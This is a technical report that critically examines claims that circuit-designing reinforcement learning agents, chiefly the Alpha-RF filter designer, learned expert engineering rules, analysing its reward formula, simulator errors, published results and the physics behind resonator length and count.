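# Expert-like design rules in circuit-designing reinforcement learning agents, and how to recognise them

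## Circuit design, reinforcement learning and engineering rules

Designing an electronic circuit means choosing components, connecting them and laying them out so that the finished circuit does a stated job, such as amplifying a weak signal or letting one band of radio frequencies through. Software does much of this work for digital chips. Analog circuits handle continuously varying voltages and currents, and designing them is still manual, iterative and dependent on skilled engineers, according to *LOADBench* (Leibl, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026), an open collection of amplifier circuits for testing design software. Much of what these engineers know consists of rules of thumb. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained design programs by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions, receives a score for the result and adjusts itself to score higher. Some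 of the resulting designs follow engineers' rules of thumb that nobody gave the program, and some researchers have concluded that the program discovered them.

### Three design tasks

*Sizing* means taking a fixed circuit diagram and choosing the widths and lengths of the transistors, the capacitances and resistances, and the small steady currents that keep the transistors in their working range. Leibl and colleagues define sizing as the inverse of simulation. A simulation computes a circuit's performance from its sizes, while sizing finds sizes that produce a wanted performance. Sizing is harder because a target may have many solutions or none, and because improving one property, such as bandwidth, usually worsens another, such as power consumption.

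A circuit's *topology* is how its components connect, and it has to be decided before the circuit can be sized. *EXPLORE* (2026) deals with a small version of this task, in which a program is given a set of capacitors, inductors and switches plus three terminals. The program must wire them into a power converter that wastes little power and has a given ratio of output to input voltage. Other methods assemble circuits from templates that experts have verified, and *PowerGenie* (2026) notes that such methods can never go beyond their templates. These methods also inherit whatever rules the experts followed in drawing the templates.

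*Placement* means deciding where a circuit's parts go on the chip. A modern chip combines *macros*, which are large ready-made blocks such as memories, with much smaller *standard cells*, such as logic gates. Research test cases typically have hundreds of macros and tens of thousands of standard cells, according to *RollPlace* (2026), and industrial chips have more. Most learning-based methods therefore place only the macros and leave the cells to conventional software. The usual aim is to keep the wiring short. Because no wires exist yet, the program estimates their length by finding the smallest rectangle that encloses each set of connected parts and adding its width to its height. This estimate is a proxy for the final goals, which concern the chip's speed, power consumption and area.

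### Specifications, simulators and filters

In all of these tasks, the designer works from a *specification*, a list of numerical targets the circuit must meet, and checks candidate designs with a *simulator*, a program that predicts how a circuit would behave if built.

A band-pass filter, for example, passes signals in one range of frequencies and blocks those above and below it, as a radio receiver must do to separate its channel from neighbouring ones. The middle of the range is the *centre frequency* and its width is the *bandwidth*, which engineers often give as a fraction of the centre frequency. A filter centred on 30 GHz with a relative bandwidth of 10% passes roughly 28.5 to 31.5 GHz. The *transmission*, written S21, measures how much of a signal entering at port 1 comes out at port 2. It is a ratio of wave amplitudes, so a size of 1 means the whole signal gets through and 0 means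 none of it does.

Engineers quote transmission in decibels (dB), computed as 20 log₁₀|S21|. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so an amplitude ratio of 0.1 is −20 dB and corresponds to 1% of the power. At −3 dB about half the power gets through, and at 0 dB all of it does. *Rejection* is the blocking of unwanted frequencies. A stricter rejection target is more negative, since −30 dB lets through a tenth as much power as −20 dB. *Insertion loss* is the signal the filter loses within the band it should pass.

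### Engineering rules

An *engineering rule* is a reusable guide from a requirement to a design choice. Filter designers have one about resonators, structures that respond strongly near one frequency and that a designer couples in a row to make a filter: for stronger rejection, use more of them. A single resonator separates frequencies only weakly, as *Microelectromechanical Resonators for Radio Frequency Communication Applications* (2013) explains. The benefit of adding more is easy to compute for a standard family of filters, the Butterworth filters. For the low-pass version, which passes everything below an edge frequency u₀, Gibert (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, gives the transmitted fraction of the power at frequency u as

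1 / (1 + (u/u₀)²ⁿ),

where n is the filter's *order*. (In a band-pass filter made of coupled resonators, the order is the number of resonators.) At twice the edge frequency a filter of order 3 transmits 1/65 of the power, or about −18 dB, and one of order 5 transmits 1/1025, or about −30 dB.

In the measurements of *Spinwave Bandpass Filters for 6G Communication* (2025), filters of order 5 improved rejection by over 10 dB relative to order 3, but their insertion loss was roughly triple at the higher frequencies. A designer who also has a loss target therefore has a reason to use the smallest number of resonators that gives enough rejection.

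Placement engineers put memory blocks and other macros near the chip's edge because macros in the middle cut the remaining area into separate regions. *Reinforcement Learning Policy as Macro Regulator Rather than Macro Placer* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that cells that belong together then end up in different regions, so the wires between them get longer and signals arrive late. *Shift-Left Techniques in Electronic Design Automation* (2025) observes that programs that minimise estimated wire length still often put macros in the middle. In one comparison in *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026), two layouts with columns of macros in the interior had timing shortfalls of 54 and 23.54 nanoseconds, against 9.42 for a layout with every macro at the periphery. Different programs made these layouts, so edge placement may not account for the whole gap. *MAGE* (Kahng, Kundu and Pramanik, 2026)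 lists boundary placement first among six expert principles, with the qualification "whenever feasible".

A third rule, from analog layout, is to place matched devices, such as the two input transistors of an amplifier, symmetrically. A transistor's properties shift with its position and surroundings, and in a symmetric arrangement the shifts can cancel. Maji, Zhao and colleagues (2025) state in *Late Breaking Results* that this works when the property varies linearly across the layout and the circuit's performance depends linearly on the property. Otherwise, symmetry may not help. Their reinforcement learning program, which judged layouts by simulated performance, produced unconventional layouts for a current mirror, a comparator and an amplifier. All of them had less mismatch or offset than the symmetric layouts from existing tools.

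No program could beat a law of physics in that way. Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, hold in every circuit, whether it is designed well or badly. An engineering rule rests on such laws but adds a goal and some conditions, usually unstated, under which following the rule serves the goal. Most engineering rules are *heuristics*, meaning that they usually lead to good designs but don't guarantee them.

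Some design rules are conventions, which mainly make designs easier to compare. For example, the reference amplifiers of Leibl and colleagues all use a single supply rail and ground, but amplifiers that follow another supply convention also work, and the benchmark makes allowance for programs that use one. An agent trained on performance alone has little reason to reproduce a convention, so if one appears in its designs, the first thing to check is how its developers set up the task.

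Chip factories also issue "design rules", but these are geometric limits, such as the minimum gap between two wires. Checking software flags any layout that breaks one. The rules define what the factory can make reliably, but not which of the permitted designs are good.

### How an agent learns to size a circuit

Gürsoy, Uhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Lighthouse RL*, trained a program to size an operational amplifier, a general-purpose voltage amplifier, with eight transistors, one capacitor and one resistor. Eight widths, eight lengths and two component values would make 18 numbers, but some of the transistors have to match and therefore share their sizes, which leaves 11. (The matching requirement is thus part of the set-up, and nobody could credit the program with finding it.)

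The *agent* is the part that makes the decisions. It observes the current sizes and the targets, which in this case cover the gain (60 to 65 dB, or upwards of a thousandfold in voltage), the bandwidth (2 to 3 MHz) and two safety margins against unwanted oscillation, along with a requirement on the transistors' operating voltages. Its *policy*, a neural network, maps this observation to a probability distribution over actions, an action being a set of changes to the 11 numbers. The agent draws one action, the simulator computes how the altered amplifier performs, and the agent receives a *reward*. For each target i the reward includes a term

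min(0, (achieved value − target value) / scale),

so a shortfall lowers the reward in proportion to its size, and overshooting earns nothing. A design that meets every target earns a large bonus. An *episode*, meaning one complete attempt, ends at that point or after 30 steps. Training ran to 6,000 simulations and adjusted the network so that actions leading to higher total reward became more probable. On 50 new sets of targets from the same ranges, the trained agent succeeded every time, in 3.8 steps on average.

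This reward doesn't specify how to build an amplifier. If the agent learned to widen a particular transistor whenever the bandwidth target rose, it would have done so by trial and error, which is why the rule might be called a discovery. Other rewards include a design rule. Xue and colleagues trained their placement agent on a weighted sum of two scores, one for shorter wires and one for moving macros towards the edge. Their agent did not discover the edge rule, because it was rewarded for following it.

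Running thousands of simulations is practical only if each one is quick. An electromagnetic simulation of a radio-frequency filter can take minutes, so some teams first train a *neural simulator*, a network that predicts the slow simulation's output, and then train the agent on it. *Alpha-RF* (Tran, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cut the time per filter from about four minutes to under a tenth of a second this way. Any error in the network's predictions becomes an error in the agent's reward.

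The amplifier agent works step by step and observes the effect of each change before making the next. The agent in *AutoREC* (2026) similarly modifies a circuit's topology one connection at a time until the circuit's response fits a set of measurements. Alpha-RF's agent acts only once per episode, receiving the specification and outputting all the dimensions of a filter at once. *Inverse Design in Distributed Circuits Using Single-Step Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a single-step agent.

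A step-by-step agent may need few design rules, because it can reach a good design by correcting its mistakes, with little more than a sense of which direction is an improvement. A one-step agent gets no such feedback, so any link between requirement and design choice must already be in its policy. That comes closer to *design intuition*, the ability to pick a good design choice at once, without a search or an explicit derivation. However, developers can add search to a one-step agent by drawing many candidates from its policy and keeping the one that scores best, which is called *test-time sampling*.

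Claims that such agents learn something like expertise go back to the early sizing work. In *Learning to Design Circuits*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on a seventeen-transistor amplifier without giving it any rules about circuits. During training, power consumption rose while gain and bandwidth climbed to their required levels, then fell while those two held steady. The team inferred that the agent had "learnt some strategies". However, the reward formula scored the hard requirements until a design met them, and after that only the remaining targets, such as power and area, so an agent that simply followed the score could well go through the same two phases. By 2020 the agent in *AutoCkt* (2020) could handle changing specifications, and it met all targets on at least 96.3% of the design goals in its tests. In *AgenticSizing*, Hao, Verma and colleagues (2026) used large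 language models to size circuits of up to 55 transistors. AI tools in 2026 can also write and verify chip logic, but human engineers still decide what a chip is to do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

### What "the agent learned the rule" can mean

When someone reports that an agent has learned the resonator rule, they may mean only that its finished filters fit the rule, with more resonators in those with strong rejection than in those with weak rejection. Anyone can check this by counting resonators. But a program that drew filters at random and discarded those that missed their specifications could produce the same pattern, because filters with too few resonators would fail the strict specifications.

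The report may instead be about how the agent responds to a change in the specification, for example that it adds resonators when the rejection target becomes stricter and the rest of the specification stays fixed. This is a claim about the policy, and testing it means deliberately changing the input and observing what the agent does.

A stronger claim is that the agent's network represents the rule and uses it, meaning that an internal state representing "strict rejection, hence more resonators" drives the choice. Good responses are not enough to establish this, because a network might produce them by handling many cases separately, without a general rule. Researchers would have to find the state in the network's activations, alter it, and see whether the number of resonators changes.

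Finally, the speaker may mean that the agent understands why the rule holds. An engineer with this understanding knows that each added resonator steepens the edges of the band but also adds loss, and can work out from this when to stop adding them. It is much less clear what would show the same understanding in an agent that outputs only a list of dimensions.

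## The claim that a filter-designing agent learned expert intuitions

Alpha-RF, the one-step filter designer, comes from a team at the University of California, Davis, and Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment and design software. In their abstract, Tran and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "has discovered many expert-like design intuitions". They describe two in the body of the paper. The agent makes resonators shorter when the requested centre frequency is higher, and uses more of them when the rejection target is stricter. The strength of this evidence depends on how the program arrives at a design and what the team measured.

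The paper by Tran and colleagues is listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), most likely as a workshop paper. Its ICML entry names no session, but the entry's web address has the same form as that of *Oral Presentations 1* (2026), a workshop session on wireless networks. The main-conference papers in a list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, have addresses of a different form. Workshops usually review submissions more lightly than the main conference does.

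### From a layout to its predicted response

Each filter is a channel inside a printed circuit board with two metal layers. Rows of *vias*, copper-plated holes that join the two layers, form the side walls. The gaps between neighbouring vias are much smaller than the signal's wavelength, so the signal stays inside. Columns of vias across the channel divide it into resonators, and the signal passes from one resonator to the next through an opening in each column.

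Ten numbers describe a layout:

(N, L, cw₀, …, cw₇).

N is the number of resonators, from 2 to 7. L, the length of each resonator, ranges from 2.0 to 3.6 mm and determines the centre frequency. The remaining numbers are the widths of the openings, from 1.2 to 2.6 mm, which control how strongly neighbouring sections couple. A filter with N resonators has N + 1 openings, so only a seven-resonator filter needs all eight widths, and the program sets the unused ones to zero. The team chose the form of every design, a straight row of equally long resonators, and the agent only fills in its dimensions.

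The neural simulator takes a picture of the layout as its input. The program draws this picture on a grid of 584 by 90 pixels, each 50 micrometres wide, marking vias with 1 and everything else with 0. A ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, converts the picture into 168 numbers, which are the real and imaginary parts of the transmission and of the reflection at each port, at 28 frequencies from 26.5 to 40 GHz. Because the input is a picture, the team could also test the network on plain waveguides, which lie outside the filter template. They base their claim that the network learned Maxwell's equations on its accuracy in that test.

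To train the network, the team ran a full-wave simulation, which solves the field equations numerically, on 100,000 layouts. Each simulation took four minutes on average, so running them one after another would take about 278 days.

On layouts it had not seen, the network's outputs were off by 0.012 on average. Tran and colleagues convert this to about 0.1 dB where nearly all of the signal gets through and about 1 dB at −20 dB, and consider it good enough for practical work. At −30 dB, where the amplitude is only 0.032, the same error would be roughly 3 or 4 dB, and at −40 dB it would be larger than the signal. The agent's training included rejection targets as strict as −60 dB. If the network is no more accurate on weak signals than on strong ones, the reward for meeting such targets was mostly noise.

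Narrow filters pose a different problem. The simulator's 28 frequencies are 0.5 GHz apart, and the narrowest band the agent had to design for is 0.56 GHz wide (2% of 28 GHz), so only one or two of those frequencies fall inside it.

### The specification and the reward

The agent receives five numbers:

- the centre frequency, from 28 to 39 GHz;
- the relative bandwidth, from 2% to 20%;
- the peak transmission, from −6 to −1 dB, which limits the insertion loss;
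- the transmission at a frequency 5% above the upper edge of the band, from −60 to −10 dB;
- the transmission at a frequency 5% below the lower edge, from −60 to −10 dB.

During training, the program draws each number in a request independently and uniformly from its range, so some requests are impossible to meet. For example, a filter centred on 39 GHz with a 20% bandwidth would pass signals up to 42.9 GHz, but the simulator's output stops at 40 GHz. On such requests, the agent can only learn which failure is penalised least.

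That cost comes from the reward. The program reads the five achieved values off the layout's predicted response and computes

R = 0.3 r_f + 0.3 r_b + 0.2 r_t + 0.1 r_a + 0.1 r_l,

where the five terms score the centre frequency, the bandwidth, the peak transmission, and the rejection above and below the band. For the centre frequency and bandwidth, the program divides the smaller of the requested and achieved values by the larger, so that an error in either direction lowers the score:

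r_f = (smaller frequency / larger frequency)⁵

r_b = (smaller bandwidth / larger bandwidth)³.

The high powers make errors expensive. A centre frequency 10% too low brings r_f down to 0.59. The other three terms equal 1 whenever the design meets or beats its target. When it falls short, they are ratios of decibel values:

r_t = requested transmission / achieved transmission

r_a and r_l = achieved rejection / requested rejection.

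One of the published designs shows how this works. The request was for 33 GHz, a bandwidth of 20%, a peak transmission of −1 dB, and rejection of −20 dB above the band and −10 dB below. In full-wave simulation the filter had a centre frequency of 32.80 GHz, a bandwidth of 22.6% and a peak transmission of −1.34 dB, and it met both rejection targets. The frequency term is 0.970, the bandwidth term 0.693 and the transmission term 1/1.34 = 0.746, so

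R = 0.3 × 0.970 + 0.3 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.746 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.848.

This formula does not include the length or number of resonators. Unlike the placement agent of Xue and colleagues, Alpha-RF's agent was rewarded for following either rule only through the filter's predicted response, so the word "discovered" is fair to that extent.

### How the agent chooses a layout

Tran and colleagues trained the agent with an existing algorithm, Truncated Quantile Critics. It trains the policy alongside other networks, called *critics*, which learn to predict the reward a layout will earn for a given specification. The policy then shifts towards layouts with higher predicted rewards. Critics tend to overestimate rewards, which can steer the policy towards poor layouts. To counter this, each critic predicts a range of possible rewards, and the algorithm discards the highest predictions. This protects the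 policy from the critics' errors but not from errors in the neural simulator, because the critics learn from the simulator's scores. The algorithm also gives a bonus for randomness, which keeps the policy trying varied designs.

The number of resonators needed special treatment because it has to be a whole number. The network could output a value x between −1 and 1, and the program could round it:

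N = 2 + round(2.5 (x + 1)).

A slight change in x usually leaves N the same, so training would get no signal about which way to move x. Early in training the outputs also cluster near zero, so the agent would rarely try more than one or two of the six possible values of N. The team instead had the network output six scores, one for each N from 2 to 7. A *Gumbel-Softmax* layer adds random noise to the scores and turns them into six weights that sum to 1. The simulator receives the N with the largest weight, while the training update uses the smooth weights, which respond to small changes in the scores.

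The other nine numbers come from bell-shaped distributions, whose centres and spreads the network computes from the specification. In the team's formulas, these centres and spreads do not depend on the N the agent has drawn. For a given specification, candidates with two and six resonators therefore get their opening widths from the same distributions, although a human designer would choose the widths to suit the number of resonators. Unless the policy nearly always draws the same N for a given specification, many of its candidates will combine an N with values that do not suit it.

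Test-time sampling can filter out the policy's weaker layouts. The paper's introduction says the agent produces a layout in one pass, "optionally sampling a few candidates". But for the published designs, the team drew 10,000 candidates per specification and ranked them by the reward that the neural simulator predicted. This took about 7.3 seconds on a single graphics card. Running the policy took 0.36 seconds, and most of the rest was spent rendering the layouts as images and simulating them. Average reward rose steadily with the number of candidates, so the published designs are better than the policy's typical single attempt.

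### Six filters and the engineers' versions

The team demonstrated Alpha-RF on six specifications. For each, the table gives the requested values, the neural simulator's prediction for the chosen design, and the full-wave simulation result ("true").

| Design | | Centre (GHz) | Bandwidth (%) | Peak transmission (dB) | Above band (dB) | Below band (dB) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | requested | 35 | 20 | −2 | −20 | −10 | |
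| | predicted | 34.35 | 20.9 | −1.92 | −23.00 | −12.92 | 0.9693 |
| | true | 34.25 | 23.6 | −1.39 | −28.09 | −11.33 | 0.8517 |
| 2 | requested | 31 | 6 | −3 | −20 | −10 | |
| | predicted | 31.45 | 6.0 | −4.18 | −26.67 | −15.71 | 0.9265 |
| | true | 31.15 | 6.1 | −1.89 | −23.00 | −14.97 | 0.9783 |
| 3 | requested | 31 | 15 | −2 | −20 | −10 | |
| | predicted | 30.95 | 14.5 | −1.94 | −17.81 | −8.50 | 0.9448 |
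| | true | 30.75 | 14.6 | −1.27 | −17.51 | −7.77 | 0.9299 |
| 4 | requested | 31 | 10 | −3 | −20 | −10 | |
| | predicted | 31.25 | 9.9 | −3.60 | −22.56 | −13.59 | 0.9476 |
| | true | 31.15 | 9.9 | −2.13 | −19.48 | −17.54 | 0.9813 |
| 5 | requested | 33 | 10 | −3 | −20 | −10 | |
| | predicted | 34.10 | 9.97 | −3.41 | −17.11 | −15.78 | 0.9134 |
| | true | 33.55 | 9.8 | −1.63 | −21.01 | −10.57 | 0.9612 |
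| 6 | requested | 33 | 20 | −1 | −20 | −10 | |
| | predicted | 33.35 | 20.1 | −1.82 | −29.06 | −13.40 | 0.8903 |
| | true | 32.80 | 22.6 | −1.34 | −24.62 | −10.31 | 0.8484 |

Two of the published figures do not fit the reward formula. The paper gives the predicted bandwidth of design 5 as 0.997, which must be a misprint for 0.0997, so this report uses 0.0997. For design 1, the paper gives a predicted reward of 0.9693, but the formula gives about 0.936. The other rewards are within 0.004 of the formula's values.

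Tran and colleagues call a filter satisfactory if its centre frequency and bandwidth are within 10% of the request and its other three values meet their targets. By that definition, only designs 2 and 5 are satisfactory in full-wave simulation. Design 4 misses one rejection target by half a decibel, and design 3 misses both. The bandwidths of designs 1 and 6 are 18% and 13% too wide, and design 6 also loses too much signal. The paper's claim that results exceed specifications is true of individual values, such as peak transmission, which is better than requested in five of the six filters.

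Experienced engineers designed filters for the same six specifications, and the team scored their work with the same formula.

| Design | Alpha-RF reward | Engineers' reward | Alpha-RF time (s) | Engineers' time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8517 | 0.7466 | 7.3 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 0.9783 | 0.9190 | 7.2 | 14,760 |
| 3 | 0.9299 | 0.9781 | 7.4 | 14,400 |
| 4 | 0.9813 | 0.8354 | 7.1 | 7,200 |
| 5 | 0.9612 | 0.9699 | 7.3 | 8,100 |
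| 6 | 0.8484 | 0.9300 | 7.5 | 6,300 |

Alpha-RF scored higher on designs 1, 2 and 4, and the engineers on 3, 5 and 6. Alpha-RF averaged 0.925 and the engineers 0.897. Since each won three designs, "comparable" describes the results better than the abstract's "super-human".

The scoring also favours the agent, which trained on this exact formula. The paper does not say whether the engineers knew the formula. An engineer who stopped once a filter met the specification could have scored as low as 0.80, the result when centre frequency and bandwidth are both 10% low and everything else is on target. The engineers' design 4, at 0.8354, may therefore meet the specification, while Alpha-RF's, at 0.9813, narrowly fails it. The paper gives only the rewards for the engineers' designs, not the measured values needed to check this. Their design 1 scored below 0.80, so it must have missed part of the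 specification.

The difference in speed is much clearer. The engineers took between 1 hour 45 minutes and just over 4 hours per filter (the abstract gives the time in days), while Alpha-RF took about 7 seconds. The 7 seconds doesn't include the 100,000 simulations and the training, which a company would have to spread over many filters.

### Did the agent exploit the simulator's errors?

An agent trained on a neural simulator can learn to produce layouts whose rewards the simulator overestimates. Keeping the best of 10,000 candidates increases this risk, since a candidate may rank first because of a prediction error in its favour. If either had happened on a large scale, the predicted rewards would be well above the true ones.

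The true reward is higher than the predicted reward for designs 2, 4 and 5, and lower for the other three. Tran and colleagues write that the true rewards are lower because of simulator error, which is right for only half of the designs. The mean predicted reward is 0.932 and the mean true reward is 0.925, but correcting the figure for design 1 lowers the predicted mean to 0.926.

However, the averages are close because two large errors cancel. The simulator underestimated the peak transmission of all six filters, by about 0.5 dB for the two with 20% bandwidth and by 2.29 dB for the one with 6%. For that narrow filter, the amplitude error is 0.19, about fifteen times the average error on the test layouts. Underestimating transmission lowered the mean predicted reward by about 0.026, while errors in bandwidth raised it by about 0.032. Nearly all of that increase comes from designs 1 and 6.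 The simulator predicted bandwidths of 20.9% and 20.1% for them, close to the requested 20%, but the actual bandwidths were 23.6% and 22.6%.

The bandwidth errors are consistent with a selection effect: among thousands of wide-band candidates, those whose bandwidth the simulator wrongly places on target will rank near the top. But the simulator may instead be inaccurate for wide bands in general, in which case the rejected candidates would have similar errors. Running the full-wave simulation on a few dozen rejected candidates, at four minutes each, would distinguish the two explanations. There is no sign that the agent systematically exploited the simulator, though six designs are too few to rule it out.

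### The two intuition findings

For the first finding, the team asked for filters with a relative bandwidth of 7%, a peak transmission of −3 dB, and rejection of −20 dB above the band and −10 dB below. They kept these targets fixed and set the centre frequency to 30, 32, 33 and 35 GHz in turn. The resonator length L of the best design fell each time the requested frequency rose. An engineer moving a filter to a higher frequency would also start by shortening the resonators.

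For the second, they fixed the centre frequency at 33 GHz, the bandwidth at 15% and the peak transmission at −1 dB. They set the rejection target above the band to −15, −20 and −30 dB in turn, and kept the target below the band 5 dB looser. When the upper target went from −15 to −20 dB, the number of resonators N in the best design rose from 2 to 4. The text gives no N for −30 dB.

The paper concludes from this that the agent "has adopted human design intuition" and can "selectively target key design parameters". The physics of these filters also requires both relations, so a program without any intuition might well show them too.

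Both findings rest on little data. If the four lengths were unrelated to the requested specification, they would fall in perfect order only once in 24 tries, so the first finding is probably not an accident. The second relies on a single increase in N, and two random picks from the six possible values would show an increase 42% of the time. Each best design is also chosen from randomly drawn candidates, so a second run with the same specification could return a different L or N. The paper reports no repeat runs to show how much they vary.

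The missing third value of N matters because following the engineer's rule does not always earn the most reward. Extra resonators lose signal, and the reward penalises that loss heavily here because the target of −1 dB for peak transmission is the strictest in the training range. A filter with a peak transmission of −2 dB instead of −1 dB loses 0.1 of reward, while one that reaches −20 dB above the band when the request was −30 dB loses only 0.033. The best-scoring design for a −30 dB request may therefore have too few resonators to meet it. If N stayed at 4 for −30 dB, the agent was following its reward, and the rule "stricter rejection, more resonators" describes its behaviour over only part of the range.

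"Selectively" is a stronger word than the published results support, because it implies that the agent changed the resonator length and left the rest of the design largely unchanged, as an engineer would. Tran and colleagues report only L for the first finding and only N for the second. The widths of the openings may have stayed the same across the four frequencies, or they may all have changed. The width values would show which happened, and the program had to produce them to draw the layouts.

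The paper also does not report what the policy proposed before selection, so the pattern in the winning designs could come from the policy, from the choice among 10,000 candidates, or from both. This would have been easy to check, at least for the number of resonators, N. The network computes a probability for each value of N directly from the specification, so printing those six probabilities for each of the three rejection targets would show whether the policy shifts towards more resonators as the target tightens.

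The paper also doesn't compare the agent with random search, in which a program would draw 10,000 layouts at random, score them with the same neural simulator and keep the best. It is hard to guess how well random search would do. If the dimensions change in steps of 0.1 mm, the smallest variation the paper mentions, there are 57,375 possible layouts with two resonators and about 44 billion with seven. The 10,000 draws would cover about a sixth of the two-resonator layouts and almost none of the seven-resonator ones, so random search might match the agent on easy specifications and fail on strict ones. With the simulator already built, the comparison would take a few seconds per specification. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the agent's success, or of the two patterns, is due to what it learned.

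In the introduction, Tran and colleagues treat the agent's performance as a sign that it learned human design intuitions. In the conclusion, they call the same performance "not surprising", given the evidence of such intuitions. This reasoning is circular unless there is separate evidence for the intuitions, and the only such evidence the paper offers is the two findings. The team did not look inside the network. The network computes its scores for N and its values for the nine dimensions from one shared set of internal features, so any state representing "strict rejection" would have to be in those features, if the network has one.

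## What counts as rediscovering an engineering rule

Filter engineers had written down both of Alpha-RF's rules long before anyone trained the agent. Tran and colleagues cite a 2008 article for the link between resonator length and centre frequency, and a 1964 handbook for the link between the number of resonators and rejection. The agent saw neither text, and its designs agree with both. Calling this a rediscovery implies more than agreement, however. A workable definition has three conditions:

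- nobody supplied the rule to the agent, directly or indirectly;
- the task left room to succeed without the rule;
- the agent's choices depend on the rule.

Developers can supply a rule without stating it. They can reward the agent for following it, as Xue and colleagues did with edge placement, or restrict the agent's actions so that every design obeys it, as Gürsoy and colleagues did with matched transistors. They can also train the agent on experts' circuits, or start each design from a half-finished one.

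Alpha-RF meets this condition with one reservation. Its ten outputs include the number of resonators and their common length, the quantities engineers use to state the two rules. The agent had to find out which way to move each quantity, but not that a filter can consist of resonators or that their length is worth controlling. The team also modelled the reward on a human designer's judgement of whether a layout is satisfactory, which gave the agent a designer's goals but not a designer's methods.

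An agent's designs are good evidence that it has rediscovered a rule only if the task could also be solved by breaking that rule. If every filter that meets a given specification has at least four resonators, any program that solves the task will use at least four, even one that guesses until a guess works. We can then learn something about filters from its designs, but very little about the program.

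The last condition requires the rule to come from the agent, so it excludes a pattern that appears only after a later step selects the best layouts.

### Forced, favoured and conventional rules

How much room a task leaves for breaking a design rule depends on what happens to a design that breaks it. A design that breaks a *forced* rule cannot meet the specification. A design that breaks a *favoured* rule can still meet the specification, but it earns less reward. Breaking a *conventional* rule does not reduce performance, and people follow it because other people do.

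Biologists make a similar distinction between traits that evolve more than once. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, reviews the evolution of nervous systems using two terms from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A forced move, as in chess, is the only option that avoids disaster, while a good trick is one of several workable options, good enough that separate lineages arrive at it. Both can evolve repeatedly, so repetition alone does not show which kind a trait is.

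The standard example of a convention is the QWERTY keyboard, which Sholes and Densmore patented in 1878. According to American Scientist's *Keyboards, Codes and the Search for Optimality*, it persists because it is good enough and already established, not because it is the best possible layout.

A rule's class can change with the task or the reward. Placing macros at the chip's edge helps with timing, but it may not increase a reward for short estimated wires. Rules therefore have to be classified for each agent's own task, and a textbook calculation can largely determine the class of Alpha-RF's two rules.

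### Why a higher frequency means a shorter resonator

Each of Alpha-RF's resonators is close to a flat rectangular box with metal walls. The lowest frequency at which such a box resonates is

f = (c / 2√εᵣ) · √(1/W² + 1/L²),

where c is the speed of light, W the width of the box and L its length. The number εᵣ describes how much the board's insulating material slows the wave. At this frequency half a wavelength fits across the box and half a wavelength along it, so a shorter box resonates at a higher frequency.

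Tran and colleagues give neither the width of the channel nor the board material. Assuming W = 4.0 mm and εᵣ = 3.5, the formula gives

- 29.9 GHz for L = 3.6 mm,
- 33.4 GHz for L = 3.0 mm,
- 37.8 GHz for L = 2.5 mm.

Solving the equation for L gives lengths of 3.59, 3.21, 3.06 and 2.79 mm for the four frequencies in the team's test, 30, 32, 33 and 35 GHz. The openings in the walls shift the true values somewhat, but the length still decreases as the frequency rises.

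The agent had to change L to raise the frequency much. It could not narrow the channel, because the template fixes the width. It also could not use a higher resonance of the same box, because under the same assumptions the next one is at about 46 GHz even for the longest resonator allowed, and the simulator's output ends at 40 GHz. Changing the openings moves the frequency a little, but the openings also set the bandwidth, which the team held at 7% throughout the test.

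The reward then makes a wrong frequency expensive. Suppose the request is for 35 GHz and the agent delivers a filter centred on 30 GHz that is perfect in every other respect. The frequency term is (30/35)⁵ = 0.463, so the total is

R = 0.3 × 0.463 + 0.7 = 0.839.

No filter centred on 30 GHz can score higher on that request. Alpha-RF's six published filters averaged 0.925 in full-wave simulation. A filter can reach that score only if its centre frequency is within about 5.6% of the request, which means 28.3 to 31.8 GHz for a 30 GHz request and 33.0 to 37.1 GHz for a 35 GHz request. These ranges do not overlap, so any optimiser that scores this well on both requests has to use a shorter resonator for the 35 GHz filter. The ranges for 32 and 33 GHz do overlap, so an optimiser could in principle score 0.925 on each while using the longer resonator for the 33 GHz filter.

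The six published filters missed their centre frequencies by about 1.2% (root mean square). An optimiser with independent, normally distributed errors of that size would put all four lengths in the right order about 96% of the time, against 4% for lengths unrelated to the requested frequency. The team's result therefore rules out an agent that ignores the requested frequency, but nobody would have expected an agent with such high rewards to ignore it. The result doesn't distinguish Alpha-RF from other competent optimisers, which is the comparison that matters for a claim about intuition.

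Even a random search, with no training, would reproduce the length rule if it were repeated for each frequency. If a program drew L at random between 2.0 and 3.6 mm, about one draw in eight would suit a 33 GHz request to within 2%, so a batch of 10,000 random layouts would contain roughly 1,200 with a suitable length. Far fewer would also have suitable openings, but the top-ranked layout would very probably have a length near 3 mm.

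This agent has to follow the length rule, largely because the template fixes the channel width. If the width were adjustable, a designer could keep L at 3.6 mm and reach 35 GHz by narrowing the channel from 4.0 to about 3.0 mm. An agent that could change either dimension and still shortened the resonators would be showing a preference, and it would make sense to ask where that preference came from.

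### How many resonators a rejection target needs

The resonator rule takes more work, because the number needed depends on what kind of filter the designer has in mind. Designers who want steep edges often use Chebyshev filters, a standard family in which the transmission ripples slightly inside the band. In exchange, it falls faster outside the band than in a Butterworth filter of the same order. An ideal Chebyshev filter of order n transmits the fraction

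1 / (1 + ε² Tₙ(Ω)²)

of the power. Here ε² = 10^(r/10) − 1, where r is the ripple in decibels. Ω measures the distance from the middle of the band on a scale where the band's edge is at 1. Outside the band Tₙ(Ω) equals cosh(n · arccosh Ω), which grows roughly exponentially with n. To find the order that achieves a rejection of A decibels, set the fraction equal to the target and solve for n:

n ≥ arccosh √[(10^(A/10) − 1) / (10^(r/10) − 1)] / arccosh Ω.

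In the team's test the centre frequency was 33 GHz and the bandwidth 15%, so the band ran from 0.925 to 1.075 times the centre frequency, or from 30.5 to 35.5 GHz. The reward checks rejection 5% above the upper edge, at 1.129 times the centre frequency, or about 37.2 GHz. The standard conversion from a band-pass to a low-pass scale puts this point at

Ω = (1.129² − 0.925 × 1.075) / (1.129 × 0.15) ≈ 1.65.

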